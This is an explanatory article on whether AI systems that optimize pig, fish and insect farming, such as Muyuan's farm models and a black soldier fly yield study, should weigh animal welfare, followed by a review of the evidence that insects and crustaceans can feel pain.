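# Should AI that optimizes animal farming weigh the welfare of animals that may be sentient?

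## What do AI systems decide on animal farms, and what are they told to maximize?

Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to continuously monitor and manage farmed animals. Dairy farmers had electronic cow tags and milking robots long before farms used machine learning. Newer systems detect coughs, set the ventilation and work out each pen's feed recipe, and some now answer farm workers' questions in plain language. Suppliers sell them mainly to pig and poultry companies, but also to fish farms. Several research groups are building versions for the black soldier fly, *Hermetia illucens*, whose larvae eat organic waste and mostly become animal feed.

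Nearly all of this software serves a production goal, such as more meat from the same feed or fewer hours of labour. People disagree about whether it should also weigh the animals' welfare. The question is harder for insects, because nobody knows whether they feel anything.

### Sentience, welfare and objectives

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, which can occur without any felt pain. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back before feeling pain, because the spinal cord triggers the reflex without input from the brain. A flinch alone is therefore good evidence of nociception but weak evidence of pain. Few scientists now doubt that pigs and chickens are sentient. Researchers have traced the nociceptive nerve cells of fruit fly larvae in detail but still disagree about whether the larvae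 feel anything when those cells fire.

Animal welfare means how well an animal's life is going for it, but people who agree on that definition measure quite different things. In *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns*, Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997) sorted the disagreement into three conceptions that the field still uses. On the biological functioning view, an animal fares well if it is healthy and grows and reproduces normally. On the feelings view, its welfare depends on whether it suffers or enjoys itself. On the natural behaviour view, it should be able to live as its kind lives, so a pig should be able to root in soil and a sow should be able to build a nest before she gives birth.

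These views often agree, since a sick pig usually feels bad too. But a hen on open ground can scratch and dust-bathe all day yet pick up parasites that a caged hen never encounters, and a sow on a slatted floor can be in perfect health yet have nothing to root in. The views differ more for insects. A larva can grow well or badly whether or not it feels anything, so a farm that equates welfare with biological functioning can report excellent welfare for its larvae without taking a position on whether they are sentient. On the feelings view, larvae have no welfare to report unless they are sentient.

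An optimizer is software that chooses or recommends farm settings so as to make a stated quantity as large or as small as possible. That quantity is its objective. A constraint is a limit the optimizer may not cross whatever the gain. Suppose *x* stands for the settings of a barn (temperature, ventilation, feed mix), *P(x)* for the expected profit and *A(x)* for the ammonia in the air. The software's task might then be:

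maximize *P(x)*, subject to *A(x)* ≤ 20 parts per million.

Below the limit, cleaner air adds no value in the optimization unless it also raises profit. Anything that appears in neither the objective nor the constraint affects the answer only through its effect on something that does. If a pig dies the week before slaughter, *P* falls by the price of a pig, but *P* may not change if a pig goes lame and still reaches its target weight on time. The result therefore depends a good deal on who writes *P* and what they leave out.

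### Watching, advising and controlling

Farm AI does three different jobs, and one pig farm in Yancheng, in China's Jiangsu province, uses it for all three in the same building. According to China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026), a four-wheeled robot from Nongxin patrols the aisle and records what the pigs eat and drink, how long they lie down, how often they cough and how much ammonia is in the air. Software on a central platform analyses the data, sends alerts to the staff, and adjusts feeding and ventilation directly.

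Software that only monitors a farm takes measurements and raises alarms, without optimizing anything. The vendor usually chooses what it measures and how bad a reading must get before the alarm sounds, considering what farms will pay for. John Deere tells readers of its farm magazine that sensor information has to be worth its cost. Tracking each chicken's feed conversion probably would not be, while sensors that cut deaths in a pig barn are much easier to sell. In the same article, Guoming Li, a poultry engineer at the University of Georgia, expects cameras to predict from a chicken's behaviour in its second week how well it will walk in its seventh, early enough for a change of diet to help. Li hopes this will "possibly improve welfare and productivity later".

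An objective starts to matter when software recommends actions, though often nobody writes it down as a formula. When feed intake in a pen falls for three days, the Nongxin system triggers a recheck of body temperature and a comparison with the drinking records. If the pattern fits earlier outbreaks, the system warns of a respiratory infection, and workers decide what to do. The system also proposes when to breed each sow, based on estimated hormone curves. The developer sets the goal by choosing what the model predicts (disease, fertility) and what the advice displays (for example, a cost or a risk of death), but the farm manager also sets it by choosing which advice to follow.

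Then there is software that controls. It holds the barn at a temperature, doses the feed and, in poultry houses, sets the length of the artificial day, which affects how much the birds eat and move. Engineers at the farming company or its supplier enter the targets, typically growth for the least feed and energy. Breeding belongs here too, and it is the slowest control of all. Breeders commonly rank animals by a selection index, a weighted sum of traits:

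*I* = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ,

where each *t* is an estimate of an animal's genetic merit for a trait such as growth rate or litter size, and each *w* is the weight that the breeding company gives to it, often the money that one more unit of the trait would bring in. A trait with no weight drifts wherever its genetic links to the other traits carry it. Staff can undo a bad temperature setting in an afternoon. A bad index stays in the herd for generations.

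Nongxin's software makes some decisions alone and may only offer suggestions on others. Chen Libing, the company's public relations director, says the misjudgment rate is about 0.7 percent and that veterinarians confirm every decision on medication, moving pigs between pens and culling. This is sensible protection against rare, grave errors. It also leaves the software in control of feed and air, which shape most of a pig's ordinary day.

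Chen reports 8 to 10 percent less wasted feed, about 30 percent less labour, 30 percent less disease, and pigs that reach slaughter weight five to seven days sooner. These are a vendor's own figures, without a comparison group. Of the four results, the fall in disease would benefit the pigs most, but Chen includes it because sick pigs cost money.

Fish and shrimp farms use the same ideas. China Daily lists fish, along with pigs, ducks and chickens, among the animals on the roughly 1,200 farms that use Nongxin's data box. On salmon farms, cameras in the net pens estimate the weight of the fish, and software slows the feeder when pellets start to sink uneaten. On some shrimp farms, an underwater microphone picks up the clicking that shrimp make as they eat, and the feeder keeps dispensing until the clicking stops. Feed is the largest running cost on most of these farms, and the usual objective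 is to maximize growth per kilogram of feed. It is also uncertain whether these animals are sentient, more so for shrimp than for fish.

### Muyuan's pigs

Muyuan, a company from Henan province, is the world's largest pig producer. It sold 77.98 million pigs in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *智能兽医走进全球最大养猪场* (2026). China slaughtered 719.73 million pigs that year, according to official statistics in Ma's *iFlytek utilizes large AI models in pig farming* (2026), so Muyuan's sales equal about 11 percent of the national total. A choice of objective at Muyuan therefore affects tens of millions of pigs a year.

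Muyuan's automation grew out of its effort to keep African swine fever, which struck China in 2018, out of its barns by filtering the air. *AI在河南丨大模型赋能，“养殖专家”随时在线* (李 and 李, 2026), a feature in the provincial newspaper Henan Daily, reports that two errors in the climate-control settings during development cost Muyuan 12 billion yuan, roughly $1.8 billion. It does not give the number of pigs affected. The errors show how much power a control system has over the animals inside it, whatever its objective.

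By July 2026 Muyuan had more than 3.3 million devices on over 1,000 farms, tracking more than 4,800 indicators and producing over two billion data points a day. Its show farm is a breeding centre near Zhengzhou, where 13 six-storey buildings hold more than 600,000 pigs. Xinhua's *돈사 24시간 순찰 로봇...中 정저우 스마트 양돈 '혁신'* (2026) reports 56,000 devices at this site, or about one for every eleven pigs. Inspection robots on ceiling rails record the pigs' condition and the surrounding temperature and humidity. Microphones pick up coughs and sneezes day and night. The climate system controls the sprinklers, windows and heating automatically, and the feeding system adjusts the feed recipe for each batch to the pigs' weight and stage of growth. Muyuan also selects its breeding animals at the centre directly from the pigs it raises for sale, which lets it skip the costly upper tiers of a conventional breeding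 pyramid.

On top of the devices, Muyuan has a language model for pig farming, 猪小牧 (Zhu Xiaomu), which it built with Alibaba Cloud. Muyuan engineer Liu Genyue said in 大象新闻's *奋进“十五五”豫商勇担当⑱| 牧原* (2026), part of a provincial publicity campaign for local business, that development began in 2024. The group tested the model on more than a thousand of its farms in 2025 and opened it to other Chinese farmers in June 2026, according to Liu. A worker photographs a pig or asks why the piglets are eating less, and the model replies with likely causes and a plan.

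Muyuan built an agent on Alibaba's Qwen models to diagnose disease in its pigs. According to 东方财富网, the agent combines 18 items of structured data, including the pig's physical condition, medical history and housing, with rules drawn from the practice of Muyuan's own vets. It returns a report with a diagnosis and a cost analysis. The report is only advice, but showing the cost alongside the diagnosis makes treatment look like a mistake when the medicine costs more than the pig will sell for.

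The case for the system is still strong, because most of these pigs would otherwise see no vet. Each Muyuan vet is nominally responsible for 4,000 sows and the 100,000 pigs they produce each year, and the company admits that a vet does well to cover even a tenth of them. Porcine epidemic diarrhoea can kill every week-old piglet in a farrowing room. Diagnosing it within seconds from a photograph of the droppings could prevent many deaths and presumably much misery.

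Muyuan's president, Gao Tong, told Henan Daily that the aim is to make pig farming easier and more profitable. At a conference in Beijing, he said that earlier detection of illness has lowered both mortality and antibiotic use, according to Lim (2026), *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI*. Gao also cited savings in feed, water and energy, and said that improving the feed conversion ratio (the kilograms of feed used per kilogram of growth) by even 1 percent brings a large return across 80 million pigs. In Muyuan Foods' *Annual Report 2025*, the chairman writes of barns that "create a healthy environment for hogs, making farming simpler and more effortless".

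The company repeatedly cites its costs, though. Liu put the full cost of producing a kilogram of pig at 15.7 yuan in 2022, 14 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 11.5 in August 2026. It is unclear how much of that fall is due to the software, since feed prices and breeding also affect the figure. The business column 松果财经 (2026) reports in *牧原，引导养殖业找回确定性* that Muyuan set a target in 2021 of cutting the cost of each pig by 600 yuan, and had cut 323 by May 2026. Costs still differ by up to 4 yuan per kilogram between its best and worst farms, even though they use the same breeds, feed and equipment. Muyuan attributes this gap to the experience of the people in charge and wants the model to pass its best managers' judgment on to the rest. "Best" here largely means lowest cost per kilogram, so a manager who keeps more pigs alive will tend to do well, but one who spends more to keep them comfortable will not.

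The most direct criticism of the system comes from an advocate who saw it at work and concluded that it tracks health but not welfare, as the animal advocacy group Species Unite reports in *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*. Whether that is right depends on what welfare means. If welfare is biological functioning, the advocate is mistaken, because catching infections early and keeping piglets alive improves welfare. Steady temperatures and clean air are worth having on any view. If welfare is a matter of feelings, the advocate has a point. The data that Muyuan's people mention in public are body temperature, feeding, coughs and unspecified "behaviours". Some of the 4,800 indicators may well bear on distress or boredom, but nobody at the company cites one. If welfare requires natural behaviour, the criticism clearly holds, because controlling the ventilation cannot give a pig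 on the fifth floor soil to root in.

Muyuan Foods (2025) included a section on animal welfare in its sustainability report. But a topic in a report, or even a sensor reading, affects the pigs only if the control software or the manager's targets take it into account. *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026) reports a broader worry among critics that such tools, including ones that can detect pain, may do more to sustain intensive farming than to improve it.

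### Larvae by the square metre

The objective in pig farming has to be inferred from speeches and cost figures, but one research team working on black soldier fly farming has stated its objective explicitly. *Application of Machine Learning Techniques to Discern Optimal Rearing Conditions* (Muinde, Tanga and colleagues, 2023) defines "optimize" as finding the combination of rearing conditions that gives the greatest weight of larvae at harvest.

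Their data came from a mechanized factory, which they do not name, between February and September 2022. Workers there reared the young larvae on one feed for three to seven days, moved them to another for seven to ten, then sieved them out just before they turned into pre-pupae, washed them and weighed them. The team recorded 13 inputs for each batch. These covered the type of feed in each phase, the depth of the feed and the daily amount per larva, the length of the rearing beds, the number of days, the weight of young larvae loaded, how many of them made up a gram, and how cleanly workers had separated them from the old feed. The target variable was the wet weight of the harvest divided by the area of the bed:

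*y* = weight harvested (kg) / (bed length × bed width, in m²).

The team trained seven standard models to predict *y* from the inputs. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Its *R*² was 0.81, meaning it accounted for 81 percent of the variation in yield between beds, compared with 67 percent for plain linear regression. Yields ranged from 5.8 to 48.4 kilograms per square metre, and the random forest's predictions were off by about 15 percent on average.

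The result is less reliable as a guide to action. The abstract lists feed depth among the five most important variables, but the discussion reports no correlation between feed depth and harvest and calls it unimportant. The discussion favours beds of about 16 metres in the first phase and 10.5 in the second, but the conclusion recommends 45 and 35. Both recommendations are also based on patterns in past batches, and nobody deliberately changed the beds to test the effect.

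Bed length, the variable the model ranked highest, also needs a second look because part of what the model learned to recommend may be crowding. The best and worst batches started with nearly the same load of young larvae, 0.85 and 0.83 kilograms, but the best spent its second phase on a 10.5-metre bed and the worst on a 46-metre one. If the beds were equally wide and each load stayed together, the larvae in the best batch lived more than four times as densely as those in the worst. Yield per square metre tends to rise when the same number of animals share a smaller area. The factory's experts credited short beds with being easier to monitor and manage, and both explanations may be true.

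The dataset cannot show whether crowding would be bad for the larvae, even on the narrowest view of welfare. Muinde and colleagues could estimate how many larvae went into a bed from the weight loaded and the number per gram, but the factory only weighed what came out. A bed where a third of the larvae died and the rest grew fat can produce the same weight as one where nearly all of them lived. The dataset also lacks temperature and humidity, and the team proposes to add environmental variables in later work. These choices are not careless by the standards of the field, because the team wanted to raise the supply of animal feed and picked the variable that measures it.

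Digital twins take the same approach further. A digital twin is a computer model of a farm that sensor data keep up to date, and the operator can test settings on it before applying them. All About Industries' *Better Protein Supply Through AI-Supported Insect Breeding* describes one such project, FLY4FOOD. Germany's research ministry funds the project, and its partners include two Thai universities. Its platform is meant to control breeding conditions and feed conversion for black soldier flies, whose larvae the article calls "true protein reactors". The project plans a life-cycle analysis to measure environmental effects alongside output, but the article mentions no similar analysis of effects on the larvae.

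For an earlier European project, CoRoSect, Tapio, Karhapää and colleagues (2022) listed what a decision-support system for farms raising black soldier flies, mealworms and house crickets should monitor, in *D3.1 Characterisation /description of biological, technical and economic requirements*. Their key performance indicators for crickets include mortality as well as growth and feed conversion. For mealworms, they warn that high density can lead to cannibalism, incomplete development and slower growth. They raise these as production problems, but they are also clearly failures of biological functioning, so a system that tracked them would pick up some of what harvest weight misses. However, farms monitor flies and mealworms mainly as whole containers, so the data don't show the condition of individual animals, which are what would have feelings if insects have any.

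### The size of the insect industry

In *Insects Raised for Food and Feed* (2020), Abraham Rowe of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that farms raise between 1 and 1.2 trillion insects a year for those purposes, with about 79 to 94 billion alive at any one time. This is the usual figure for the number of farmed insects, but it relies on patchy company data and is now six years old, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. Even so, it comes to well over a thousand insects for every pig slaughtered in China.

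Forecasters expected that number to climb steeply. In *No Longer Crawling* (2021), the Dutch bank Rabobank estimated that demand for insect protein could rise from about 10,000 tonnes a year to half a million by 2030. Producers have struggled since then. The trade outlet AgNavigator reported the collapse of the French mealworm producer Ynsect in December 2025, and that of Goterra, an Australian firm that fed food waste to fly larvae, in June 2026. Some companies are still raising money. Lim (2026), in *‘Earlier failures do not invalidate model’*, reports that the Spanish startup InsectBiotech has raised €7.2 million for a black soldier fly plant in Andalusia, which it expects to open in the third quarter of 2027. That is much less than Ynsect spent, and Rabobank's figure of half a million tonnes by 2030 now looks unattainable.

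A smaller industry would mean fewer animals at stake, but the shake-out also affects what the surviving farms will want their software to do. InsectBiotech's co-founder, Tobias Webb, wants products that "compete on cost, not sustainability alone". Tapio and colleagues argued in 2022 that insect farms must automate feeding, cleaning and handling to lower their prices. Farms under that pressure will buy optimizers to cut costs, and will be slow to pay for ones that also pursue other goals.

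## What is the evidence that insects can feel?

Nobody has a direct test for sentience. The clearest evidence that a person is in pain is that they say so. Other animals can't, so researchers have to rely on anatomy and behaviour.

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether insects feel, because nerve circuits can produce a surprising amount of behaviour without any feeling. Most researchers think that rats and cats feel nothing after surgeons have disconnected the upper part of the brain. Yet these rats still protect their injuries flexibly, and these cats can learn simple associations, as Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*.

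Several signs together can make pain likely, even if any one of them might occur without pain. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an injured dog that winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it got hurt and seeks out painkilling drugs. Few people who saw all of these signs would doubt that the dog was suffering. Research on insect pain tries to build the same sort of case for animals whose bodies and brains are much less like ours than a dog's.

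### Eight criteria

In 2020 the British government asked Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to lead a study of which animals should count as sentient. His team's 2021 report set out eight criteria, and most later work on insects uses them. Four concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour:

1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli.
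2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its response to harm in a way that looks like relief.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against getting a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs both on one scale.
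6. It tends, guards or rubs the injured spot, which suggests that it registers where on its body the harm is.
7. It learns from harm in ways that go beyond linking a cue to a shock that arrives at the same time.
8. When injured, it values painkillers. It might learn to take them, prefer the place where it can get them, or put them ahead of food.

Assessors state how confident they are about each criterion, from very low (little or no usable evidence) to very high (no reasonable doubt). A criterion counts if they have high or very high confidence that the animal meets it. Five or more such criteria amount to "strong evidence" of sentience, and three or four amount to "substantial evidence".

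The label "strong evidence" means that the case is good enough for welfare law to treat the animals as sentient. Fischer and colleagues stress that it does not mean sentience is certain, or even more likely than not. An unconscious human patient meets the first four criteria, which would be enough for the "substantial" grade. That comparison is a little unfair, since the criteria are meant for kinds of animal and not for one individual at one moment, but it shows how little the anatomical criteria establish without the behavioural ones.

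### How the insects scored

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than 300 studies to apply the criteria to six orders of insects. It scores adults and juveniles separately.

| Order | Example from farming | Adults | Juveniles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | Black soldier fly | 6 | 3–4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | Cockroaches | 6 | 3–4 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | Honeybee | 4 | Under 3 |
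| Butterflies and moths | Silkworm | 3–4 | 3–4 (last stage only) |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | House cricket | 3–4 | Under 3 |
| Beetles | Mealworm | Under 3 | Under 3 |

Adult flies and cockroaches each meet six criteria. Both meet all four for the nervous system and the one for learning. Flies also meet the one for trade-offs, and cockroaches meet the one for tending wounds.

The low scores, such as those for beetles, come almost entirely from missing studies. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed any criterion. The one negative result that bears on the scores comes from a 2017 experiment, in which injured honeybees did not drink more of a morphine solution than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on. The bees also had access to the drugged and plain feeders at the same time,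 so they might not have connected the drug with its later effect.

An animal can fail the review's criteria, though. Barrett, Chittka and colleagues summarized the review for a general audience, and in the discussion that followed, Barrett gave the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all 302 of its neurons, and it seems to have no brain region that combines the senses. If a well-studied animal failed every criterion, it would score zero with high confidence.

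Still, a score depends heavily on how much researchers have studied the animal. Fischer and colleagues calculated that birds would have scored three out of eight on the evidence available in 1969, though birds were just as sentient then as they are now. By the same reasoning, the flies' score of six owes a good deal to research on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which geneticists have studied for more than a century. Nobody has tested most other flies.

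### Hot feeders, hot antennae and injured legs

In the best-known test of trade-offs, a 2022 experiment, bumblebees could drink from unheated feeders or from feeders heated to 55°C, with a different colour marking each kind. They avoided the heated feeders when all the sugar solutions were equally strong, but used them more as the sugar in the unheated feeders got weaker. They made similar choices when they saw only the colours, with no sugar or heat present, so they were acting on memories of both, which rules out a simple reflex at the foot or tongue. Crump and colleagues infer that bees compare harms and benefits in a mental "common currency", as people plausibly do through feelings of pleasure and pain.

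Hungry flies are less likely than fed ones to jump away from extreme heat, according to the Chittka Lab at Queen Mary University of London. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger no longer affects how likely they are to do so, which shows that the brain adjusts the response.

For decades, sceptics argued that insects never tend their wounds. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested this with 82 bees from seven colonies in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a soldering iron at 65°C, touched 28 others with an unheated iron, and left 24 untouched. In the first two minutes, the burned bees groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8. Bees touched with the unheated iron averaged 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of the heat was brief,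 and over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna much more than the other whether or not the iron had been hot.

The researchers' argument that directing a response to the exact site of an injury may require a brain now looks doubtful. In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) used light to switch on nociceptors in the abdomens of fruit flies. Intact flies ran or jumped. Headless flies never walked away, but they kicked and groomed the abdomen, where the signal came from. Grooming an antenna does involve the brain, because the antennal nerves lead there. But if the nerve cord can aim a leg at the right spot without a brain, aiming is not much evidence of feeling.

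House crickets matter more for farming. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (Manzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each cricket received three treatments: a hot iron on one antenna, an unheated iron, and handling with no iron. The observers who scored the films did not know which treatment a cricket had received. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, the team tested 80 adults from a pet supplier, half of them male, gave the treatments in random order, applied the iron at 65°C for five seconds, and filmed each cricket for ten minutes after each treatment. Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after the unheated one, and they groomed it for about four times as long as after handling alone. Neither sex nor a more stressful environment changed the result.

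A poster by Taylor (2025) reports the same site-specific grooming in a second cricket species. These results fill a gap in the score for crickets. The house cricket team is also largely separate from the group behind the 2022 review, which is useful because members of that group worked on both bumblebee experiments and the ant experiment below. However, the headless flies make grooming weaker evidence of feeling in crickets too.

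*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which looked for lasting effects of injury in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. In people, allodynia is pain from something that normally does not hurt, such as light touch on sunburnt skin, and hyperalgesia is extra pain from something that does. The team anaesthetized 300 ants, then cut off the left middle foot of 100, burned the same foot of another 100, and only handled the rest. They put the ants on a hot plate 20 minutes, 24 hours and 96 hours after the anaesthetic, and raised its temperature in steps from 25 to 42°C. In a separate test, uninjured ants had preferred 32°C to room temperature but avoided 38°C.

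At 96 hours, ants with a missing foot sped up at 36°C, while the handled ants did not speed up until 38°C. The amputees also began spending more time moving at 38°C, while the handled ants did so at 40°C. Both results fit allodynia. The evidence for hyperalgesia was less consistent, appearing in walking speed at 24 hours but not at 96. The burned ants gave contradictory results, probably because the burn did more damage than the team had intended. Only 70 of them survived to the last test, compared with 85 amputees and 87 handled ants.

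The result also has a statistical weakness. The team defined each group's threshold as the first temperature at which its movement rose significantly above its own baseline. Finding a significant rise in one group but not in another is weaker evidence of a difference than testing the difference directly. The groups' thresholds differed by only one temperature step on the hot plate.

Earlier work on fruit flies makes the ant result more believable. Flies that had lost a leg tried to escape a 38°C surface that they had tolerated before the injury, and they stayed that sensitive for three weeks. The injury had killed inhibitory nerve cells in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of the spinal cord. Injury can therefore leave an insect more sensitive to potential harm for much of its life. Whether an insect feels anything when this happens is a separate question, which Vorjans and colleagues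 do not claim to have answered.

### Moods, play and headless cockroaches

Sentience includes more than pain, and some experiments have looked for something like mood in insects, using a test that welfare scientists use on rats. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes the bumblebee version. Bees learn that a blue target on the left of a wall holds sugar water and a green one on the right does not. Researchers then show them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees that have just had an unexpected drop of sugar water fly to it sooner than other bees. After a simulated predator attack, bees respond more warily to ambiguous targets.

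In people, we would call the first group optimistic. But a taste of sugar may just make a bee keener to feed. Chittka and colleagues' stronger answer to this is a later experiment designed to separate the explanations, in which emotion-like bias still fitted the results better than changes in motivation or attention. They also argue that motivation is a mental state too, so the alternative is still an emotional explanation. This argument is weaker because biologists also use "motivation" for a readiness to act that implies no feeling.

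Bumblebees also roll small balls around, and this may well be play. They make detours to reach the balls and keep coming back although there is no food there. Young bees do it more than older ones, just as young mammals play more. A search for food does not explain the rolling well, because bees that probe an empty flower soon give up. But as Ireland (2025) reports in *Six-legged suffering*, sceptics object that nobody knows why the bees do it, let alone how it feels.

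Learned helplessness complicates all of this research. An animal that has had repeated shocks it could not escape will often stop trying to escape, even once it can. In people this looks like despair, and many animals do it, including insects. But cockroaches without heads and rats with severed spinal cords do it too, so the behavior alone may not be evidence of feeling.

Chittka and colleagues report this themselves and accept that apparent misery is not necessarily evidence of sentience. They add that antidepressants relieve helplessness in some intact insects and probably would not do so in an animal cut off from its brain. That prediction is reasonable, but until somebody tests it, the headless cockroach is a good reason to trust experiments that include a brainless control over those that do not. The hungry flies pass that test, but wound tending does not, at least when the wound is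 on a fly's abdomen.

### The case against insect pain

Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour at Dalhousie University in Canada, has made the fullest modern case against insect pain. Part of her argument is that nerve tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and insects have very little of it, so natural selection should favour circuits that use as little tissue and energy as possible. If nociception and some simple learning are enough to keep an insect alive, extra circuitry that makes injuries hurt would be wasteful.

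Researchers on the other side agree that pain must be useful to the animal. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, argues that pain is useful because it changes what an animal does later. While a reflex gets the animal away from the harm once, pain makes it avoid the place and look after the wound. Bob Fischer, who led the work on the precautionary framework, adds that feelings help any animal that moves about to prioritize among risks and opportunities.

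Nobody knows how much extra neural circuitry feeling requires, which is a problem for both sides. If it requires a large, dedicated network, Adamo is probably right about insects. If it comes with the processing a bee already does when it weighs heat against sugar, it requires no extra circuitry. Adamo's argument therefore depends on a theory of which circuits produce feeling, and there is no agreed theory.

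Adamo's anatomical argument starts from the human brain, where pain involves a network that links regions for emotion, memory and self-awareness. Insects process nociception mainly in two brain structures, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, and in 2019 Adamo saw little evidence that a network connected them. Insects also have nothing that looks like an amygdala, which organizes emotional responses to pain in mammals.

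Wiring maps of the fruit fly brain have since weakened this. Ireland reports that they show connections between the regions that process harmful stimuli. Jones and colleagues traced the output of the fly's 30 abdominal nociceptors and found that nearly half of their connections go to neurons that run up to the brain, compared with less than 30 percent for touch and position sensors. One set of these neurons leads to areas involved in learned avoidance. When the team activated the nociceptors of flies in one part of an arena, the flies avoided that part for at least 30 seconds after the signal stopped.

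The history of bird research is also a reason not to rule out feeling in insects just because their brains are built differently. Scientists once thought that only animals with a neocortex could be conscious, which would have excluded birds. Most gave up the idea after finding that a different structure in birds performs similar functions. Adamo accepts that a less integrated circuit might give insects a modest experience of pain, so the disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

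Adamo (2016) pointed out in *Do insects feel pain?* that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. An engineer could build a machine that avoids damage, learns from it, rubs a dented panel and weighs the risk of more damage against the benefit of charging its battery. The barn optimizers described earlier already compare feed, energy and growth in terms of money, and hardly anyone thinks they feel the trade-off, so a "common currency" is clearly possible without feeling.

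The robot argument is a good one against treating behaviour as proof of feeling, but nobody in the debate does that. It also applies equally to dogs. We believe that dogs feel pain because they share our ancestry and have brains much like ours, and that robots built to yelp don't because an engineer put the yelp there. Insects are somewhere in between. They have evolved nervous systems, distantly related to ours, and nobody designed their behaviour to convince us that they feel. How much the robot argument counts against them depends on how much their brain anatomy resembles ours in the ways that matter for feeling.

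The oldest objection to insect sentience is that some insects carry on as normal while badly injured. In 1984 the Australian entomologist C. H. Eisemann and colleagues collected cases of insects walking on crushed feet, mating while a partner ate them, and feeding while the food spilled out of a torn gut. Some of the review's other claims have been overturned. It denied that insects have nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, but later research found several kinds, as Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* points out. The anecdotes are harder to dismiss, since no healthy mammal behaves like that.

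Meghan Barrett, a biologist at Indiana University Indianapolis, replies that people report such cases because they are strange, and that far more studies find that injured insects become less active. An ant weighs a few milligrams and has five other legs, so a broken leg may hamper it less than it would a person. Soldiers and athletes also carry on with terrible injuries. Of the burned ants, 43 percent limped 20 minutes after the anaesthetic, compared with 3 percent of those only handled, although the people scoring the limp knew which ants had been burned. So insects do not always ignore their injuries, but nobody has explained why some ignore such catastrophic ones. These cases are probably the best behavioural evidence the sceptics have.

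The biggest gap in the supporters' evidence is on the eighth criterion. If injured insects sought out painkillers, the reflex explanation would be much harder to defend, because a reflex wouldn't lead an insect to seek relief. Healthy fruit flies will take alcohol and healthy bees will take nicotine, but nobody has yet shown that an injured insect seeks out a drug because it is injured.

### Crabs and shrimps

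The best experiments on crabs are more convincing than most experiments on insects, because the animals give up something vital. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one without another to move into. Elwood reviews experiments that gave them electric shocks inside the shell. When the voltage rose step by step, crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a less desirable type left at 15. In another experiment, 95 percent of the crabs left their shells in plain water, but only 41 percent did so when the water smelled of a predator. A reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of a predator. A day after a shock, crabs were still quicker to move into a new shell.

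Prawns, like bees, groom the affected part of the body. When experimenters brushed acid on one antenna of a glass prawn, it groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank, according to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*. But Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, found no sign that either crustaceans or insects prefer painkillers.

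True crabs, the best-studied crustaceans, score five on Birch's criteria, one fewer than adult flies. British law protects crabs but not flies. Anyone who takes the evidence on crabs seriously seems to have little reason to dismiss adult insects out of hand. However, the scores don't show that flies are more likely than crabs to feel pain, because a well-mapped nerve pathway and a crab abandoning its shell each count as one point. Farmed shrimps mostly belong to a different group from both crabs and glass prawns, and researchers have studied them much less, so the evidence for them is thinner.

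### From adult insects to farmed larvae

Almost all the evidence above concerns adult insects. Crickets have no larval stage, and farms raise them nearly or fully to adulthood, so the antenna experiment applies to them almost directly. Farms slaughter or sell live around 400 billion crickets a year, according to Smithsonian magazine. The evidence from adults applies less directly to mealworms, which are beetle larvae, and to black soldier flies, because farms kill nearly all of them before adulthood and keep only enough to breed from.

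A newly hatched black soldier fly larva has about 2,300 brain cells. By its sixth and last stage it has about 20,000, and the adult fly has about 331,000. Most of the adult's additional cells are in the optic lobes, which process what its large eyes see. The rest of the adult brain, which handles learning, memory and combining the senses, has about 42,000 cells. Leaving vision aside, a late larva has roughly half as many brain cells as an adult.

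These numbers are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many brain cells feeling requires, or whether the number is what matters. A full-grown black soldier fly larva has at least twice as many brain cells as a full-grown fruit fly larva, which is little reason to rank it above the fruit fly larva and no reason to rank it below.

The evidence that fruit fly larvae can feel is better than their simple appearance suggests. Pathways run from the nociceptors in their body wall to higher brain centres. The larvae learn to avoid smells that were paired with something unpleasant. After ultraviolet light damages their skin, they roll away from heat more readily for about a day, and they start to react to milder heat. The reaction to milder heat depends on a protein active mainly in brain neurons. Results like these give young flies a score of three or four.

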